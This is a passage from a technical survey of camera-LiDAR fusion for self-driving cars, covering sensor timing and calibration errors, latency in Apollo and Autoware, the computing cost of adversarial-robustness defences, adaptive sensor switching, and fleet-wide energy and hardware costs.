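Processing both sensors' data with the same network can save time. *UniTR* (2023) reports that this makes its processing about twice as fast and improves accuracy. But an attacker who learns the weaknesses of the shared weights may find it easier to fool both sensors, so sharing a network could reduce the independence that makes a second sensor useful as a defence.

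### Readings from different moments and slightly wrong angles

Two sensors can give conflicting readings because they measured the scene at different times. The LiDAR in nuScenes completes a scan every 50 milliseconds, so the scan nearest to a picture can be up to 25 milliseconds earlier or later. A car travelling at 30 metres a second moves 75 centimetres in that time, and its distance from an oncoming car at the same speed changes by 1.5 metres. Software can correct for the car's own movement quite well, but it has to estimate the movement of everything else. Waiting for measurements that are closer together in time reduces the error but adds delay.

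The sensors also have to stay aligned with each other. If a knock turns a camera by half a degree, an object 50 metres away appears 44 centimetres to one side of where the LiDAR measures it. *TriBand-BEV* (2026) lists the constant need for careful calibration among the drawbacks of fusion, along with delay and memory, and argues that LiDAR-only detectors are easier to maintain in the field. BEVFusion's stored list of cells also becomes wrong as soon as a camera shifts.

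Training can make a network more tolerant of such errors. Sanitz and colleagues disturbed the assumed positions and angles of the cameras at random, which lowered FastBEVFusion's score from 63.4 to 61.8. A version that hadn't trained on such errors dropped from 62.0 to 58.2. The extra training was cheap, a single pass through the data that adjusted only the fusion layers. (The column headings in the paper's table for this test appear to be swapped, judging by its main results.)

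A consistency check that tolerates larger errors is easier to fool. If ordinary timing and calibration errors can put two sensors' position readings for the same object a metre apart, a check that allows only half a metre will raise false alarms in normal traffic. If the designer allows more, an attacker can shift an object by up to that amount without triggering the check. Better synchronisation and calibration therefore make a car more secure as well as more accurate, which is one reason to count them as part of what an extra sensor requires.

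### Delay in complete driving software

The speed reported for a network in a research paper leaves out the time data spends waiting in a complete system. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured delays in Apollo and Autoware on a computer with an RTX 3090. In Apollo, finding objects in camera images took 8 milliseconds on average, combining the sensors' results took 4, and finding objects in the LiDAR's point cloud took 116.

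The LiDAR in the recordings delivered 20 scans a second, but Apollo could process only 8.6, and it dropped 52.7% of them. Apollo moves on to the newest scan and discards any older ones, which is better than saving them up. If it processed every scan in order, 114 would be waiting after ten seconds, and a new one would wait another 13 seconds. Even at Apollo's usual rate of ten scans a second, the average processing time is longer than the 100 milliseconds between scans.

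Apollo treats LiDAR as its main sensor, and the fusion step waits for the LiDAR's results before adding the camera's. The camera's list of objects may be ready after 8 milliseconds, but the planner doesn't get the combined list until more than 100 milliseconds later. When Apollo drops a LiDAR scan, the camera's results for that moment can go unused. The camera adds little delay to this system, but adding the LiDAR to a camera system would delay the camera's warnings too. A designer could let the camera trigger braking before the LiDAR has finished, but the car would then brake without the comparison that might have exposed a false object.

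Most of this delay comes from sources other than fusion. Autoware, which used only LiDAR to find objects in these tests, still took 128 milliseconds on average and dropped 6.8% of scans.

Processing also takes longer when there are more objects. One reason is that a detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them in pairs to remove duplicates. In the worst case, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes need 499,500. One earlier attack, SlowLidar, exploits this by altering 3,000 laser points at each step of its search to produce as many boxes as possible. It aims to delay the detector's output, so the car could respond too slowly even if two sensors agreed perfectly. A simple timer would detect this kind of attack more reliably than checking whether the sensors agree.

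Pham and colleagues tested milder changes that might occur in real traffic, such as noise beside objects, extra objects or objects moved closer together. The noise required fewer than 670 extra points. The average delay rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds, during which a vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels about 35 centimetres, and the share of dropped scans rose by 9%. The effect on a single scan is small, but missing scans also make it harder to predict where other vehicles are going, and the team found large errors in the predicted paths.

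The researchers used desktop computers, which draw more power than most vehicle computers can. *CLIFE* (2026) gives figures for smaller machines, in a system that watches road junctions with cameras and LiDAR. Its camera software processed 34.1 frames a second on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor and 14.2 on the older AGX Orin. One Thor could run five camera-LiDAR streams at about ten frames a second each, enough for two junctions with one stream to spare. (In that test a separate service found the objects in the LiDAR data, so the full cost was higher.)

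### What each defence costs

Defences against attacks also need computing time, and those that need the least are not always the weakest. The table shows the computing time for several defences and the best evidence for each. The evidence comes from different tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Cost | Robustness under the strongest test reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | One run of the network | 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 14% on CIFAR-100 |
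| Averaging over shifted copies | 60 to 95 ms more per image | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 raised from 46% to 51% |
| Randomised smoothing | Often about 1,000 runs | A guarantee against small changes, with high probability |
| MMCert | 100 runs | A guarantee for over 40% of videos with eight altered frames and eight altered sound samples |
| Training on attacked images | Training over six times slower, nothing extra in use | 74% on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 |
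| Odd-one-out network | Retraining about 3% of the parameters, four fused versions in use | Car detection score of 85 to 90 with one of three inputs attacked |
| Two-task check | Little, if the car already runs both networks | AUC of 95% |

Randomised smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and counts the answers. Zhang and colleagues note that Ensemble Everything Everywhere takes far less computing, but most of its robustness disappeared under their attack.

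Doing a thousand runs per frame is hard in a moving car. If FastBEVFusion processed the copies one at a time, at 17.1 milliseconds each, a frame would take 17 seconds, and a car at 30 metres a second would travel more than half a kilometre in that time. Keeping up with 12 frames a second would take about 205 processors. Processing copies in batches would reduce that number, but probably not to one or two. COMMIT's guarantees need 600,000 runs for each scene, which would take almost three hours at the same speed, so they are practical for testing a design in advance but not for deciding whether to brake.

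Averaging over shifted copies uses fewer resources. Using 49 copies on an Nvidia 1080 Ti, a processor from 2017, Lao and colleagues measured 60 milliseconds of extra delay when the copies ran in parallel and 95 when they ran in sequence. A car at 30 metres a second travels 1.8 to 2.9 metres in that time. The copies don't need to go through the whole network, which can shorten the delay. On ImageNet, against attacks that made changes of up to 3.1% and didn't take the defence into account, averaging after the first block of layers raised top-five accuracy from 26% to 45%. Averaging after the second block raised it to 49%, and after the third to 44%. Lao and colleagues point out that a system could use more copies when it has spare computing power.

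Training on attacked images moves the extra computing from the car to the manufacturer. If normal training takes a week, a sixfold slowdown means six weeks, but a company does this only once per version of the network, however many cars it sells. The network may still become less accurate. When Chen and colleagues adapted a defence called RobustDet to their object detector, the detector's score under attack rose from 0.2 to 6.2, but its score on normal images fell from 30.2 to 19.8. RobustDet also increased the computing needed to run the detector, because it replaces each of the network's filters with a set of filters and chooses how to mix them for every image. It processed 11 frames a second and took up 643 megabytes.

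Their own check between two tasks processed 20 frames a second, and the two networks together took up 350 megabytes. A car that already runs both networks needs almost no extra computing, because it only has to match two short lists of boxes. A car that runs only an object detector would have to add a second network, so the check would take about as much computing as fusing another sensor. The check also only raises an alarm, while RobustDet is meant to give the right answer.

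The lane check LD³ adds little overhead because cars already detect lane lines and estimate their position. Comparing results that the car already produces for other purposes seems to give the most protection for the overhead it adds, though a designer still has to find a relation between those results that an attacker can't easily preserve.

### Using sensors only when conditions call for them

A car's need for each sensor varies with driving conditions, so the system described in *EcoFusion* (2022) uses those conditions to select which parts of its perception network to run. Its detection score was 84.3, compared with 80.3 for early fusion and 78.0 for late fusion. In difficult conditions it used 60% less energy than late fusion.

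EcoFusion's saving depends on what it is compared with, because its energy use and delay were about the same as early fusion's. Late fusion uses a lot of energy and computing because each sensor needs its own complete detector, but a consistency check compares those detectors' separate results. A designer who saves energy by running fewer detectors may therefore lose some ability to notice an attack.

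The switching gives an attacker another target. If an attacker can hide an obstacle from each of two independent sensors 10% of the time, the obstacle goes undetected 1% of the time. Making the system treat the conditions as easy and ignore one sensor raises that to 10%. The attacker may not need to interfere with the switching. FusionRipper waits for moments when the position filter is vulnerable, and an attacker could similarly wait for clear weather, when the car ignores a sensor to save energy.

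In EcoFusion, a learned rule for switching worked better than one based on expert knowledge. The learned rule improves efficiency but might weaken security, because a rule that depends on camera images can have the same weaknesses as any other neural network. A rule based on the time of day and whether the wipers are on would be cruder, but an attacker couldn't change its output by putting a sticker in the camera's view.

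Another precaution would be to process the second sensor's data in randomly chosen frames. If the car checks 20% of frames this way, an attack that lasts ten frames has an 11% chance of avoiding every check, and one that lasts 20 frames has a 1% chance. The sensor would have to stay switched on, so this would save computing but not the sensor's power. Random checks work only if the second sensor can detect the attack. A LiDAR would expose a phantom projected onto the road, but it wouldn't detect Cao's cone.

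An attacker could also make conditions seem difficult so that every branch runs. The car would then use more energy and might respond more slowly, but it would have all its sensors. It is safer for the rule to err toward switching sensors on than off.

### Power and money across a fleet

Small differences in power add up over many cars. *Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2023) estimated that the computers in a billion self-driving cars, each drawing 840 watts for an hour a day, would cause about the same emissions as all the world's data centres did at the time. Those computers would use 307 terawatt-hours a year. On the same assumptions, every extra 100 watts per car for sensors and the computing they need would add 36.5 terawatt-hours a year.

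An 840-watt computer adds about a tenth to the energy use of an electric car that needs 16 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres and averages 50 km/h. In an hour, the car uses 8 kilowatt-hours for driving and the computer uses 0.84. The computer's share is higher in slow traffic, because it keeps running while the car stands still.

The cost per mile of extra hardware depends heavily on how much the car drives. Suppose additional sensors, and a computer powerful enough to use them, add 5,000 dollars to the price. Over 300,000 miles as a taxi, that comes to 1.7 cents a mile. Over 120,000 miles as a private car, it comes to 4.2 cents a mile, and the buyer has to pay the full 5,000 dollars at the start. A taxi company also has depots where staff can clean and recalibrate the sensors, while a private owner would have to take the car to a garage. These differences help explain why a taxi operator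 and a company that mainly sells cars to the public could disagree about whether the same LiDAR is worth buying.
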